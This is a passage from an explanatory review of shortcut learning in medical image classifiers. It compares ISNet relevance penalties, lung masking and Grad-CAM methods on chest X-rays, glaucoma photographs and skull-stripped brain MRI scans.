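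Each model was tested on the same photographs with the shapes as in training, with no shapes, and with the shapes swapped between breeds. Early masking used a U-Net to outline the dog and delete everything else. GAIN (Guided Attention Inference Network) is an earlier method that trains on a different relevance map, Grad-CAM. The table gives macro F1.

| Model | Shapes as in training | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
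|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
| Early masking | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.518 |
| ISNet | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |
| ISNet with gradient × input instead of LRP | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.851 | 0.548 | 0.299 |
| GAIN | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| Standard classifier trained without shapes | – | 0.556 | – |

The standard classifier got 192 of the 201 photographs right when the shapes appeared as they had in training, 89 with no shapes and 10 with misleading ones. ISNet's score hardly changed, and it matched that of a classifier trained without the shapes. So the penalty removed this shortcut without measurably reducing performance, but it did not make up for the lack of data. With 240 photographs and no pretraining, ISNet scored about 0.55, which was also the best score a standard classifier achieved on clean images.

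ISNet's lead over early masking is within the margin of error, since each score has a standard deviation of about 0.035. The small dataset may also have hurt early masking but not ISNet. Early masking's U-Net had to learn to outline dogs from the same photographs, and its outlines overlapped the reference outlines by only 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.88 for lungs and 0.92 for faces in larger datasets. ISNet needed outlines only for training, and a general-purpose segmentation network supplied them.

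The researchers chose $P$ using validation photographs with and without the shapes. This let them tune the penalty against the cue they wanted to remove, an advantage that a real project would lack. However, $P$ did not need precise tuning. The gap between the three tests closed at a $P$ of about 0.3, and performance stayed stable up to about 0.7.

### How a clean map can hide a shortcut

GAIN's poor result shows why the choice of relevance map matters. Grad-CAM combines the activity patterns of one late layer of the network, usually the last that keeps a spatial layout, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The map is reliable only if activity at each position in that layer comes from the matching part of the image. In a deep network, each position in the last layers may receive information from the whole image, so training can cause information about a shape in the corner to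 end up at a position that lies over the dog.

Bassi and colleagues found that GAIN's networks had done this. Their Grad-CAM maps showed no attention to the planted shapes, but their test scores fell sharply when the shapes changed. LRP maps of the same networks did highlight the shapes, because LRP traces relevance through every layer back to the pixels. The same spread of information affects late masking. Hierarchical Attention Mining, a second method based on Grad-CAM, also failed. In a chest X-ray experiment with planted shapes, its AUC was 0.951 when the test images had the shapes and 0.627 when they did not. ISNet's AUC was 0.700 in both cases.

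Gradient × input, the map that LRP becomes when $\varepsilon$ is zero, worked almost as well as LRP with a 19-layer network on the dogs. With a 121-layer network on X-rays and photographs of faces, training did not converge properly. On faces, gradient × input had a macro F1 of about 0.50 and ISNet had 0.807, whatever the shapes. A noisy map may therefore be good enough for a shallow network but not for a deep one.

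Training a network to locate an object does not make it use that object to classify the image. One model in the comparison was trained to outline the lungs and classify the X-ray at the same time. Its outlines remained accurate with the planted shapes present, but its classifications relied on the shapes, with a macro F1 of 0.667 when they were familiar and 0.156 when they were misleading. A network with an attention mechanism, which learns which areas to emphasise, did worse than the standard classifier. Without masks to learn from, it emphasised the areas that reduced the training loss, which were the shapes.

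Pretraining did not solve the problem either. Bassi and colleagues pretrained a Vision Transformer, another type of image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. On X-rays with planted shapes, pretraining raised the model's macro F1 from 0.685 to 0.963 when the shapes were familiar, but lowered it from 0.327 to 0.031 when they were misleading. On faces, pretraining improved the score without shapes from 0.645 to 0.726, but also made the model more vulnerable to misleading shapes. By Marty and colleagues' reasoning, pretraining helps when it makes the core rule easier to express, but here it seems to have made the shortcut easier to express too.

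### Tests on X-rays from other hospitals

Planted shapes are convenient because researchers know exactly where the cue is. Real X-ray collections may contain many cues, so Bassi and colleagues also trained on merged collections, in which source and diagnosis coincide, and tested on images from elsewhere. They reused the penalty settings from the X-rays with planted shapes, so they needed no outside images for tuning.

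| Model | COVID-19, external macro F1 | Tuberculosis, external AUC | Tuberculosis, in-distribution macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DenseNet-121 | 0.546 | 0.576 | above 0.985 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.550 | 0.728 | 0.839 |
| Early masking | 0.645 | 0.667 | 0.955 |
| ISNet | 0.773 | 0.809 | 0.974 |

The tuberculosis result is more convincing. The tuberculosis images used for training came from an international programme covering nine countries, mostly in eastern Europe and the Caucasus, and the healthy ones came from a hospital in California. The external test used images from Shenzhen in China and Montgomery County in Maryland. Each place supplied broadly similar numbers of healthy and tuberculosis cases, so a model could gain little by recognising the source. The standard classifier's AUC fell from 0.999 in distribution to 0.576, not far above guessing, while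 ISNet reached 0.809. ISNet scored lower than most of the models on the in-distribution test, as expected, because it no longer uses cues that still work there.

The COVID-19 test is harder to interpret. The training set had 4,644 images in each class, with COVID-19 images from a hospital in Brescia and both other pneumonia and normal lungs from the Californian hospital. The external test took each class from a different source, with COVID-19 images from the Valencia region, pneumonia from a hospital in Maryland, and normal lungs from Shenzhen and Montgomery County. A shortcut could therefore still work on the external test, as DeGrave and colleagues had warned.

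ISNet's errors make this a real concern. Of the 1,295 test images of other pneumonia, the standard classifier labelled 608 as COVID-19, early masking 420 and ISNet 4, although the diseases produce similar signs on an X-ray. Yet ISNet labelled 157 of the 370 healthy patients as having pneumonia, and the source of an image had not helped to distinguish these two groups in training. This pattern could arise because a source cue remained inside the lungs, or because the network had learned the signs of COVID-19 well and those of other pneumonia less well. The test cannot separate the two explanations.

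Some evidence favours the second. Dertkigil, a radiologist and one of the paper's three authors, marked the lesions in 30 test X-rays without access to the LRP maps. The strongest spot on ISNet's map lay inside a marked lesion in 8 of 10 COVID-19 images, 6 of 10 tuberculosis images and 4 of 10 pneumonia images. These counts support the claim only moderately, because ISNet had classified all 30 images correctly and the counts do not account for how much of the lung the marks covered.

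### Why early masking scored lower

Bassi and colleagues think that early masking introduced a shortcut of its own. Blacking out everything outside the lungs makes their outline, size and position stand out. If these differed between the training collections for reasons unrelated to disease, a network could use them to tell the classes apart. LRP maps of the early-masking models showed relevance along the borders of the lungs, and for tuberculosis even in the black area, whose only recognisable feature was its shape.

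The explanation fits the other results fairly well. Early masking nearly matched ISNet on dogs, where the outlines were too rough to be informative, and fell furthest behind on X-rays. But this evidence is indirect, and a direct test would be to evaluate a classifier trained on the silhouettes alone. Blurring the borders did not improve performance on external images, which counts somewhat against the sharp edge itself being the cause.

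Errors in the masks could also have contributed. Early masking requires a second network whenever the classifier is used, and the classifier cannot use anything that network wrongly removes. In the tuberculosis test, the result depended on the threshold at which a pixel counted as lung. The researchers chose 0.3 because it worked best on their validation images. A threshold of 0.5 would have raised the external macro F1 from 0.576 to 0.631, although it made the masks slightly less accurate. The researchers could not have discovered this improvement without the external images.

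ISNet can also use cues in the outline of the lungs. To ignore the background, the network must work out where the lungs end, and the penalty does not stop it from using their shape. Its maps showed no strong attention to the borders, so it probably made little use of these cues.

A classifier trained on masked lungs performs badly on whole X-rays, so it still needs the second network at test time. When Bassi and colleagues removed the U-Net from their early-masking model after training, its macro F1 on the external COVID-19 images fell from 0.645 to 0.217. A model that labelled every image COVID-19 would score about 0.215. On faces, the same change lowered the score from 0.806 to 0.543. Training on masked images does not teach a network to ignore the background, because the background is always black and nothing in training determines how the network will respond to shoulders, text or a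 heart. ISNet receives the background in every training image and is penalised for using it, so it can work on whole images afterwards.

### What the penalty costs

Penalising use of the background helps little when the background is harmless, and may make the model worse. Bassi and colleagues trained models to recognise five lung conditions and normal lungs in 112,179 X-rays from the Californian hospital alone, then tested them on 2,265 from a hospital in Massachusetts. Because the training images for every class came from the same hospital, the models could not use the source of an image to infer the diagnosis. The average AUC on the external images was 0.687 for ISNet, 0.721 for early masking and 0.720 for the standard classifier, with overlapping error margins of about ±0.03. The gap was wider on validation images from the original hospital, where ISNet scored 0.735 and the standard classifier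 0.802.

Much of the external loss came from pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. ISNet's AUC for it was 0.690, compared with 0.783 for the standard classifier. Losing useful evidence at the edge of the lung does not easily explain this gap, because early masking, which deletes the background, reached 0.777. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues scored 0.692, about the same as ISNet, so penalising the background seems to have hurt more than deleting it. The penalty may have made training harder, or the outline that early masking exposes may itself be informative about a collapsed lung.

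Poor masks also affect ISNet, although it needs them only during training. The automatically generated lung masks sometimes left out areas that disease had made very opaque, so ISNet tended to avoid those areas, even though they may contain the clearest signs of illness. The masks also excluded the part of the lung that overlaps the heart, which contained the only marked lesion in one pneumonia image. In another image, the map highlighted the armpit, which some training masks had wrongly included as lung.

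On the face photographs, one pass through the training data took about 1,300 seconds for ISNet and 240 seconds for the standard classifier. ISNet's total training time was about 82% longer than that of early masking, even with the U-Net's training included in the early masking total. Once trained, ISNet is as fast as the standard classifier and about 70% to 108% faster than early masking, which has to run two networks.

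ISNet's training time also grows with the number of classes, because every class needs its own map. This is why the dog experiment used three breeds of the 120 available. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, proposed three versions that avoid the problem. One of them, Selective ISNet, makes a single map for each image. It starts from the class with the lowest score and explains the log-odds of that class instead of the score itself. If $z_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $P_c$ its predicted probability, then

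$$\ln\frac{P_c}{1-P_c} = z_c - \ln \sum_{c' \neq c} e^{z_{c'}} .$$

The right-hand side contains the scores of all the classes, so a marker that changes any of them can appear in the map. Another version, Dual ISNet, sends relevance back from all the scores at once. Positive relevance from one class can then cancel negative relevance from another, making the network appear to use the background less than it does. Dual ISNet therefore adds a second map that carries only positive relevance. Bassi and colleagues report that the faster networks also resisted background cues and outperformed several existing methods on external test data.

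### Cues inside the lungs, and newer penalties

Like lung masks, these penalties leave cues inside the lungs untouched, and Bassi and colleagues acknowledge that foreground features may be biased too.

*Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also uses masks to supervise attention. It relies on class activation maps, which have known weaknesses and are the simpler forerunner of Grad-CAM. A discriminator network learns to distinguish these maps from real lung masks, and the classifier learns to produce maps that the discriminator classifies as masks. As with ISNet, the masks are needed only during training.

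A network trained this way could still use the background. The discriminator receives a map without its X-ray, so it can test only whether the map looks like a pair of lungs, not whether it covers this patient's lungs. The maps show only positive evidence for the correct class, so they would miss a marker that works by lowering the other classes' scores. Like GAIN's maps, they come from the last convolutional layer and could fail to show reliance on the background in the same way. One measure of success was the amount of activation outside the mask, which is close to what the training reduces directly, so a fall in that measure is weak evidence that the network has stopped using the background.

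A follow-up by the same group, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, drops the discriminator. It adds a penalty of

$$\max(0,\; A_{\text{outside}} - A_{\text{inside}}),$$

where the two terms are the total activation outside and inside the lungs. This is a loose restriction, because the penalty vanishes as soon as half the activation lies inside the lungs, and the other half can remain on text and borders.

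The follow-up's treatment of the lungs themselves is more original. During training, it blurs the lung area to weaken texture, shuffles it in tiles to disturb shape, and halves its brightness. If one of these changes affects the output much more than the others, the loss increases. This discourages a network from depending on a single property such as brightness, which could reduce its reliance on some source cues within the lungs. But a diagnosis does not necessarily depend equally on texture, shape and brightness, and scanner differences can affect all three.

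With both penalties, the F1 of a DenseNet-121 rose from 0.899 to 0.931. The test images came from the same multi-source database as the training images, so they probably contained the same shortcuts. Batchuluun and colleagues also enlarged the smaller classes with flipped, rotated, brightened or blurred copies before dividing the data, so versions of the same X-ray could have ended up in both training and testing. Only 1,345 of the 5,000 viral pneumonia images were originals. The higher score may reflect generally better training, but it does not show that the network relies less on the background. Removing a shortcut would normally lower an in-distribution score or leave it unchanged, as it did for ISNet on tuberculosis.

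## X-rays and eye photographs with the diagnostic region removed

Lung masks and relevance penalties both rely on the evidence for a diagnosis lying inside a region that people can outline in advance. Researchers can test this by removing the region and training a network on what remains. If the network still makes the diagnosis, it has either learned a shortcut, in which case restricting the input would help, or found real signs of disease outside the region, in which case the restriction would do harm.

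Sadre and colleagues ran this test on COVID-19 X-rays merged from several sources, where a shortcut was almost guaranteed. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Théo Sourget and colleagues ran it on ordinary X-rays from a single hospital and on photographs of the back of the eye.

### Five versions of each image

The X-rays came from PadChest, a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 images. The lung masks came from the *CheXmask Database*, for which Gaggion, Mosquera and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to outline the lungs and heart in five public collections. Sourget and colleagues dropped side views, unusable images and images without a reliable mask, leaving 93,203. The task was to recognise five conditions: pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall), pneumonia, pneumothorax, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and an enlarged heart.

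The eye photographs came from Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 images. According to *Optic Disc Segmentation in Fundus Images* (2026), 1,009 of the images are for training and 336 for testing, and 1,074 of the 1,345 were taken with one of the three cameras. The task was to recognise glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. The region of interest was the optic disc, where the nerve fibres leave the eye. The disc has a hollow at its centre, called the cup, which widens as fibres die, so doctors compare the size of the cup with that of the disc.

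For each collection, Sourget and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on five versions of the images:

- the whole image;
- only the region of interest, cut precisely along its outline;
- only the bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the region;
- everything except the outlined region;
- everything except the bounding box.

They then tested every model on all five versions. The bounding box hides the shape of the region. For the lungs, it also includes the heart and the margins where fluid collects, which a precise mask excludes.

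### High scores without the lungs

For effusion, the model trained on whole X-rays had an AUC of 0.86 when the lungs were missing, 0.47 when it received only the precisely cut-out lungs, and 0.91 when it received only the bounding box. The model seems not to have used the lungs at all, but there are two other possible reasons for the AUC of 0.47.

One reason for the poor score with the lungs alone is anatomical. The fluid in an effusion lies around the lungs, so a precise mask may remove the evidence. When Sourget and colleagues gradually enlarged the lung masks, performance approached that on whole X-rays only after the masks had grown considerably. The other reason is that the model's training images did not include lungs on a black background. The researchers compared the network's internal features for whole and masked versions of the same X-rays, using a similarity score with a maximum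 of 1. For patients with effusion, the similarity was 0.90 with the lungs removed, 0.86 with the bounding box alone and 0.73 with the lungs alone, the version on which the model performed worst. Models trained and tested on the same version all had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93 for effusion, including the model that received only the lungs.

The models trained without the bounding box give better evidence of a shortcut. Their training images lacked the lungs, the heart and most of the surrounding fluid, and every test image was in the same format. Yet their AUC was at least 0.85 for effusion, and 0.74 for pneumonia, the lowest of the five conditions. Sourget and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Its AUC was 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the edges of the image contained more predictive information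 than those three facts.

Part of the extra information could come from the X-ray machine, which affects the whole image. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) broke down PadChest by manufacturer. Two makes of machine each produced about half of their 69,122 training images, but 219 of the 248 pneumothorax cases came from one make. On those images, a classifier that recognised only the make would have an AUC of about 0.69 for pneumothorax. The make cannot account for the extra information about every condition, because cases of enlarged heart were split almost evenly between the two.

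Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, which hides patches of an image and records how the model's output changes. SHAP attributed some of the evidence for an enlarged heart to pacemakers and some to the heart itself. In images without the lungs, it highlighted areas near the edge where the researchers could see nothing relevant.

A radiology resident with five years' experience then read 75 of the test X-rays, 15 in each version. In 30 of them, either the lungs or the bounding box around them had been removed. Those 30 images contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found two. Both were in images where the lungs had been cut out precisely, and one was an enlarged heart that was still visible. This suggests that the networks were not using signs a doctor would recognise. However, only one person read the images, and the paper gives no matching count for whole X-rays, which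 the resident also found difficult without knowing the direction of the beam.

### Better scores from the optic disc alone

The eye photographs gave nearly the opposite result. These are the AUCs for models trained and tested on the same version:

| Version of the photograph | Glaucoma AUC |
|---|---|
| Optic disc alone, cut along its outline | 0.78 |
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Bounding box around the disc | 0.64 |
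| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the bounding box | 0.44 |

Restricting the models to the region that doctors examine seems to have improved their performance, as one might hope with about 1,000 training images. They did best with that region alone and were close to guessing without it. However, the differences are uncertain. If a fifth of the 336 test photographs showed glaucoma, for example, the 95% margin of error on an AUC of 0.68 would be about 0.08 either way.

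The best score is also hard to interpret because the size of the mask alone could reveal the label. A precise mask clearly shows the size of the optic disc, and a large disc is not in itself a sign of glaucoma. Sourget and colleagues tested whether the models used mask size by enlarging the masks in one class of test photographs and leaving the other class unchanged. When the masks on the glaucoma photographs were enlarged, the disc-only model's AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement and stayed there. The model trained without the disc also improved as the blacked-out area in the glaucoma photographs grew, up to a point.

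This experiment doesn't show how much of the original 0.78 came from disc size. Enlarging a mask also exposes a ring of retina that was absent from the disc-only model's training images, which may have affected its output. Size can't easily explain the advantage over the bounding box, since a box also shows how large the disc is. The outline may contain information beyond size. The five experts who outlined the discs also made the diagnoses, so the outlines might reflect those diagnoses. A similar problem arises with mask outlines in brain scans.

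A relevance map would not have revealed any of this. SHAP highlighted the optic disc, the right place, but could not show whether the model was using the cup or the size of the disc. It also highlighted the border of the photograph, where the three cameras differ.

### What the external test can show

Sourget and colleagues also tested the models on images from two other sources. They used 22,004 American chest X-rays from the ChestX-ray14 collection and 18,000 eye photographs from AIROGS, a glaucoma-screening challenge. The table gives the AUCs.

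| Trained on | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Effusion | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax | Glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Bounding box only | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Outlined region only | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Everything except the outlined region | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Everything except the bounding box | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

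The whole-image models did best on four of the six tasks. For effusion, they scored 0.72, compared with 0.53 for models trained on the lungs alone. These results are weak evidence against masking, because only the whole-image models were tested on the kind of input they had been trained on. Both the published paper and the preprint describe the external images as whole. Bassi and colleagues' early-masking model also failed when it received whole X-rays, so the masked models would be expected to score low even if they had learned the right signs.

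The whole-image models transferred poorly, even though the image format was familiar to them. The table does not show whether a lungs-only model would do better or worse in a new hospital if its inputs were properly masked. The models trained without the lungs scored near chance, perhaps because their shortcuts do not exist in the American X-rays or because the unfamiliar format disrupted the models.

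For pneumothorax, the lungs-only models did statistically significantly better than the whole-image models despite the handicap, scoring 0.60 against 0.56. This could be because the whole-image models had relied on cues outside the lungs that were specific to PadChest.

A fair version of the X-ray test was feasible, because the *CheXmask Database* also has masks for the American images. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria found in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) that 98.8% of the masks for their 21,834 X-rays from that collection passed the recommended quality check.

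### Matched comparisons of whole and restricted images

Some later experiments prepared training and test images identically. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*, used 10,486 X-rays from the American collection and five conditions, including pneumonia and fluid within the lungs. They enlarged each lung mask slightly to make a tight mask and much more to make a loose one. A ResNet-50 had an average AUC of 0.794 on whole X-rays, 0.786 with tight masks and 0.792 with loose ones. The corresponding figures for a DenseNet-121 were 0.783, 0.777 and 0.782.

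So masking lowered performance by less than one point, and a wider margin recovered most of that loss. The drop was larger for pneumonia, at about two points under tight masks for both networks. However, Miao and colleagues tested only within the same collection, so the drop could come from losing useful anatomy, shortcuts or both. They also split the data by image instead of by patient, which could let a network recognise a patient from training.

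For glaucoma, some evidence comes from new hospitals. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) trained three networks on whole eye photographs from Bangladesh and a fourth on a square around the optic disc. The fourth also received a map of the disc and cup, and measurements such as the cup-to-disc ratio. When a photograph seemed to show glaucoma, short-sightedness or a healthy eye, they gave the disc network's output half the weight in choosing among those three classes.

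Combining the whole-image networks with the disc network changed accuracy on the original collection by only 0.1 points. On 800 photographs from REFUGE, a public glaucoma collection, it raised balanced accuracy by 7.4 points (95% interval 5.1 to 9.5). The gain on another collection, ORIGA, was 2.1 points. The whole-image networks had classified most healthy eyes in REFUGE as glaucomatous and only 24% as healthy. The combination correctly classified 41% of the healthy eyes, and the disc network alone 60%. Using the disc network alone to separate the three classes would have lowered accuracy on the original collection by 2.1 points.

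The disc network helped on new photographs. It received them in the format it had been trained on, unlike the masked models in Sourget and colleagues' external test. This result does not isolate the effect of restricting the input, because the disc network had extra anatomical information from a segmentation network trained on other photographs, and because Sourav and colleagues added the disc network to the whole-image models instead of replacing them.

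### Signs of glaucoma outside the optic disc

Restricting a glaucoma model to the optic disc removes some of the evidence of the disease. *Precision Medicine in Glaucoma* lists several signs that ophthalmologists look for, including thinning of the retina's nerve-fibre layer and wasting of the tissue around the disc. The nerve fibres run across the retina before they reach the disc, so damage to them can show some distance from it.

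Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, measured how much a network can learn from the area around the optic disc. They used 13,551 photographs of 3,592 patients at a glaucoma clinic in Leuven, Belgium. They blacked out a circle centred on the disc and trained a new ResNet-50 for each circle size, with diameters from 10% to 60% of the image width. The disc spans about 23% of the image height on average.

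The AUC was 0.94 on whole photographs and about 0.92 with a 20% circle removed. It fell to 0.88 at 30%, when the edge of the disc disappeared, but only to about 0.87 at 60%, when the disc and a wide area around it were gone. Hemelings and colleagues also tested photographs with only the circle kept. The AUC was 0.67 with a 1% circle and 0.93 with a 60% circle. The disc and its surroundings evidently carry much of the same information, so a network can do without either one and keep most of its accuracy.

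The result also held on REFUGE, whose photographs came from other clinics, with an AUC of 0.87 on whole photographs and 0.80 with the 60% circle removed. Hemelings and colleagues cut the external photographs in the same way as the training ones, so the comparison is fair.

The Chákṣu photographs probably also contain information about glaucoma outside the disc, but it was too faint to learn from so few examples, which would explain the near-chance scores without the disc. Sourget and colleagues had 1,009 photographs for training and adjusted only the last part of their network, while Hemelings and colleagues had 9,541 and adjusted all of it. Hemelings and colleagues also left out patients with suspected but unconfirmed glaucoma, which made the task easier. If the information was there but too faint to learn, restricting a small dataset to the disc removes little that the network could have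 used, while the same restriction on a larger dataset might remove useful information.

Hemelings and colleagues also showed why retraining matters. In a second task, networks estimated the cup-to-disc ratio, and the network trained on whole photographs had an R² of 0.77. When the researchers hid a 20% circle from this network without retraining it, its R² dropped to zero, but with a 60% circle hidden it was 0.17. Lost information cannot explain the zero, because the larger circle removes more information. The network may have mistaken the 20% black circle for an optic disc, which is about the same size. Retraining with the 60% circle removed raised the R² to 0.37. The PadChest score of 0.47 for lungs alone also came from a model that had not been retrained, so the masking itself, and not only the lost information, may have affected it.

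### Telling a distant sign from a shortcut

A cue's position does not determine whether it is legitimate. A lung mask excludes the heart, which is the core feature for diagnosing an enlarged heart, but keeps scanner noise, which is spurious. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), Achara, Manickam and colleagues mapped the contributions of shortcuts and of the intended task in five image collections, and found that the two were entangled in some cases.

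Human readers cannot settle the matter either. According to Hemelings and colleagues, doctors can see damage to the nerve-fibre layer only after about half of it is lost, even in photographs taken to show it. A network may therefore detect real disease where a specialist sees nothing. The resident's result of 2 out of 35 does not prove that the PadChest models had no real signs of disease to use.

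It is better to start by asking how the disease could leave evidence outside the hidden region. Glaucoma often damages the nerve-fibre layer where it is thickest, in two areas above and below the optic disc on the side nearer the temple, so evidence should appear there. Hemelings and colleagues averaged relevance maps over all 2,643 test photographs. With the disc hidden, the averaged maps highlighted those two areas.

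Researchers can check how much disease a region of a chest X-ray leaves out by comparing it with the marks that radiologists make. Chapagai and colleagues drew a region around the lungs and heart, with an added margin. In three collections, it contained on average between 96.3% and 99.0% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal. A network trained without that region could not easily get a high score from the signs that radiologists normally mark. Such a region would also make a better mask than the precise outline of the lungs, although it would let in more text and equipment.

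Age could still be a confounder, even though the mechanism is plausible. In the Leuven data, none of the patients under 20 had glaucoma, compared with 44% of those aged 40 to 59 and 82% of those aged 80 or over, and networks can estimate age from photographs of the retina. Hemelings and colleagues thought that age had only a limited influence because the models' performance was higher than the correlation of 0.56 between age and glaucoma. But an AUC and a correlation are on different scales, so that comparison doesn't show that age had little influence. Ranking the Leuven patients by age group alone would give an AUC of about 0.78, calculated from the published figures for each group. The networks did better than that without the disc, so they probably used more than age, but age could account for much of their AUC of 0.87. Their success on REFUGE doesn't rule this out, since older people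 are more likely to have glaucoma there too.

Age is a risk factor, so a model that uses it is not simply wrong, but inferring age from a photograph adds nothing for a doctor who already knows the patient's date of birth. Testing the model on patients of similar age, or measuring how much the photograph improves a prediction from age, would show whether the model provides anything more. Sourget and colleagues' comparison with birth year, sex and beam direction was a partial test of this kind.

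The same approach works for equipment. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, so a drain in the X-ray strongly predicts the diagnosis but doesn't help find undiagnosed patients. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. This check depends on accurate labels for the equipment. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five X-rays, they found drains in three that an automatic method had labelled as having none.

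Researchers can also edit the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping text markers. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a generative model that adds a chosen disease to an existing X-ray. If a classifier's estimate for some other disease then rises, it may be using the added disease as a cue for the other. Training on the edited X-rays removed most of these false associations but introduced a new one. Each edit had added only one disease, and the retrained classifier tended to miss a disease when another was present.

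## Brain scans: the edge of the mask as a new shortcut

Removing part of an image can add a cue as well as take one away. Bassi and colleagues suspected that blacking out the background of an X-ray had turned the outline of the lungs into a shortcut, but their evidence was indirect. Later work tested the idea more closely on brain scans, where masking is a routine early step.

In brain imaging, the masking step is called skull-stripping. Software finds the brain in a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan and sets everything else to black, including the scalp and skull. *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* (2025) recommends it because it directs a model to the brain and reduces non-biological differences between datasets. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) supports the second reason.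 Given a record of scanner settings, a network picked out the matching scan at the first attempt 87.3% of the time when the scans included the skull and 79.3% when they did not. The skull therefore carries information about the scanner, but most of that information is also in the brain tissue.

Skull-stripping is especially common in studies that train networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease. These studies often have only a few hundred patients, while a single scan can contain nearly ten million voxels (three-dimensional pixels), so a network could learn many irrelevant details.

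### Accuracy with and without the skull

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, examined what networks gain from this step. They used 990 scans of 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 scans of 201 people without it, matched for age and sex. The scans came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a widely used research collection.

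Tinauer and colleagues put all scans of one person into the same part of the data, whether training, validation or test. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019) had found that when slices of the same person's scans were in both training and validation, balanced accuracy was 1.00 in validation but 0.75 on an independent test set. Tinauer and colleagues also started from a network that Wen and colleagues had designed, but its 42 million adjustable weights were far too many for 1,980 scans, so they shrank it until it stopped overfitting, at 0.3 million weights.

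The researchers warped every scan to fit a standard brain template and made eight versions of it, four showing the whole head and four only the brain. In each set, one version was greyscale and three were black and white, each with a different brightness threshold above which everything turned white. Converting to black and white removes the contrast between grey and white matter. At the lowest threshold, a brain-only scan is close to a solid silhouette. Higher thresholds also show the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain that widen in Alzheimer's disease, and then the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory that shrinks early in the disease.

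The table gives the average accuracy over up to 30 training runs for each version. The last two columns show how the same networks performed on scans from the researchers' own university in Graz, Austria.

| Version of the scan | ADNI, whole head | ADNI, brain only | Graz, whole head | Graz, brain only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% | 52.5% | 58.5% |
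| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 52.2% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% | 69.5% | about 68% |

On ADNI, stripping the skull from the scans raised accuracy from 71.1% to 81.6%. Reducing the stripped brains to black and white at the high threshold left accuracy at 81.6%, so the networks hardly needed the contrast between tissues. The low threshold tests the outline more directly because it leaves little else in the image, and the networks still reached 78.1%.

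In the whole-head column, however, black-and-white images reached 78.0% at the high threshold without skull-stripping. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that strong contrast drives performance, whether it comes from real structures such as the ventricles or from preprocessing. They had tuned the network's size on skull-stripped greyscale brains, which may have put whole heads at a disadvantage.

Individual runs varied considerably around the averages. Each test set contained only about 54 people, and 95% of the runs fell between 61.3% and 82.5% for greyscale heads and between 74.4% and 88.0% for stripped greyscale brains.

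### Relevance at the brain's outline

To find out which parts of the scans mattered, Tinauer and colleagues used a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that traces only positive evidence, and averaged the resulting maps over the test scans. For skull-stripped greyscale brains, most of the relevance lay along the boundary of the tissue, where the mask had created a sharp edge against the black background.

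They then compared these maps with those for the other versions. The maps for the near-silhouettes were the closest match, with a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the greyscale whole heads. This suggests that networks trained on full greyscale detail relied heavily on the outline, as the networks trained on near-silhouettes had to. The match was far from complete, though, as the areas containing the top 40% of relevance overlapped by only 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

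A map of this kind also can't distinguish an artificial edge from the tissue beside it. The brain's outer layer, the cortex, lies directly under the edge of the mask and thins in Alzheimer's disease.

### The same networks on scans from Graz

The Graz scans provide an out-of-distribution test, with 358 scans of 178 patients from a dementia registry and 401 scans of 304 controls from a study of older residents. In a supplement, Tinauer and colleagues report that the accuracy of the skull-stripped greyscale models fell by about nine points, to 72.9%, while that of the whole-head models stayed about the same. The skull-stripped models' advantage over the whole-head models shrank from 10.5 points on ADNI to 0.6 on the Graz scans.

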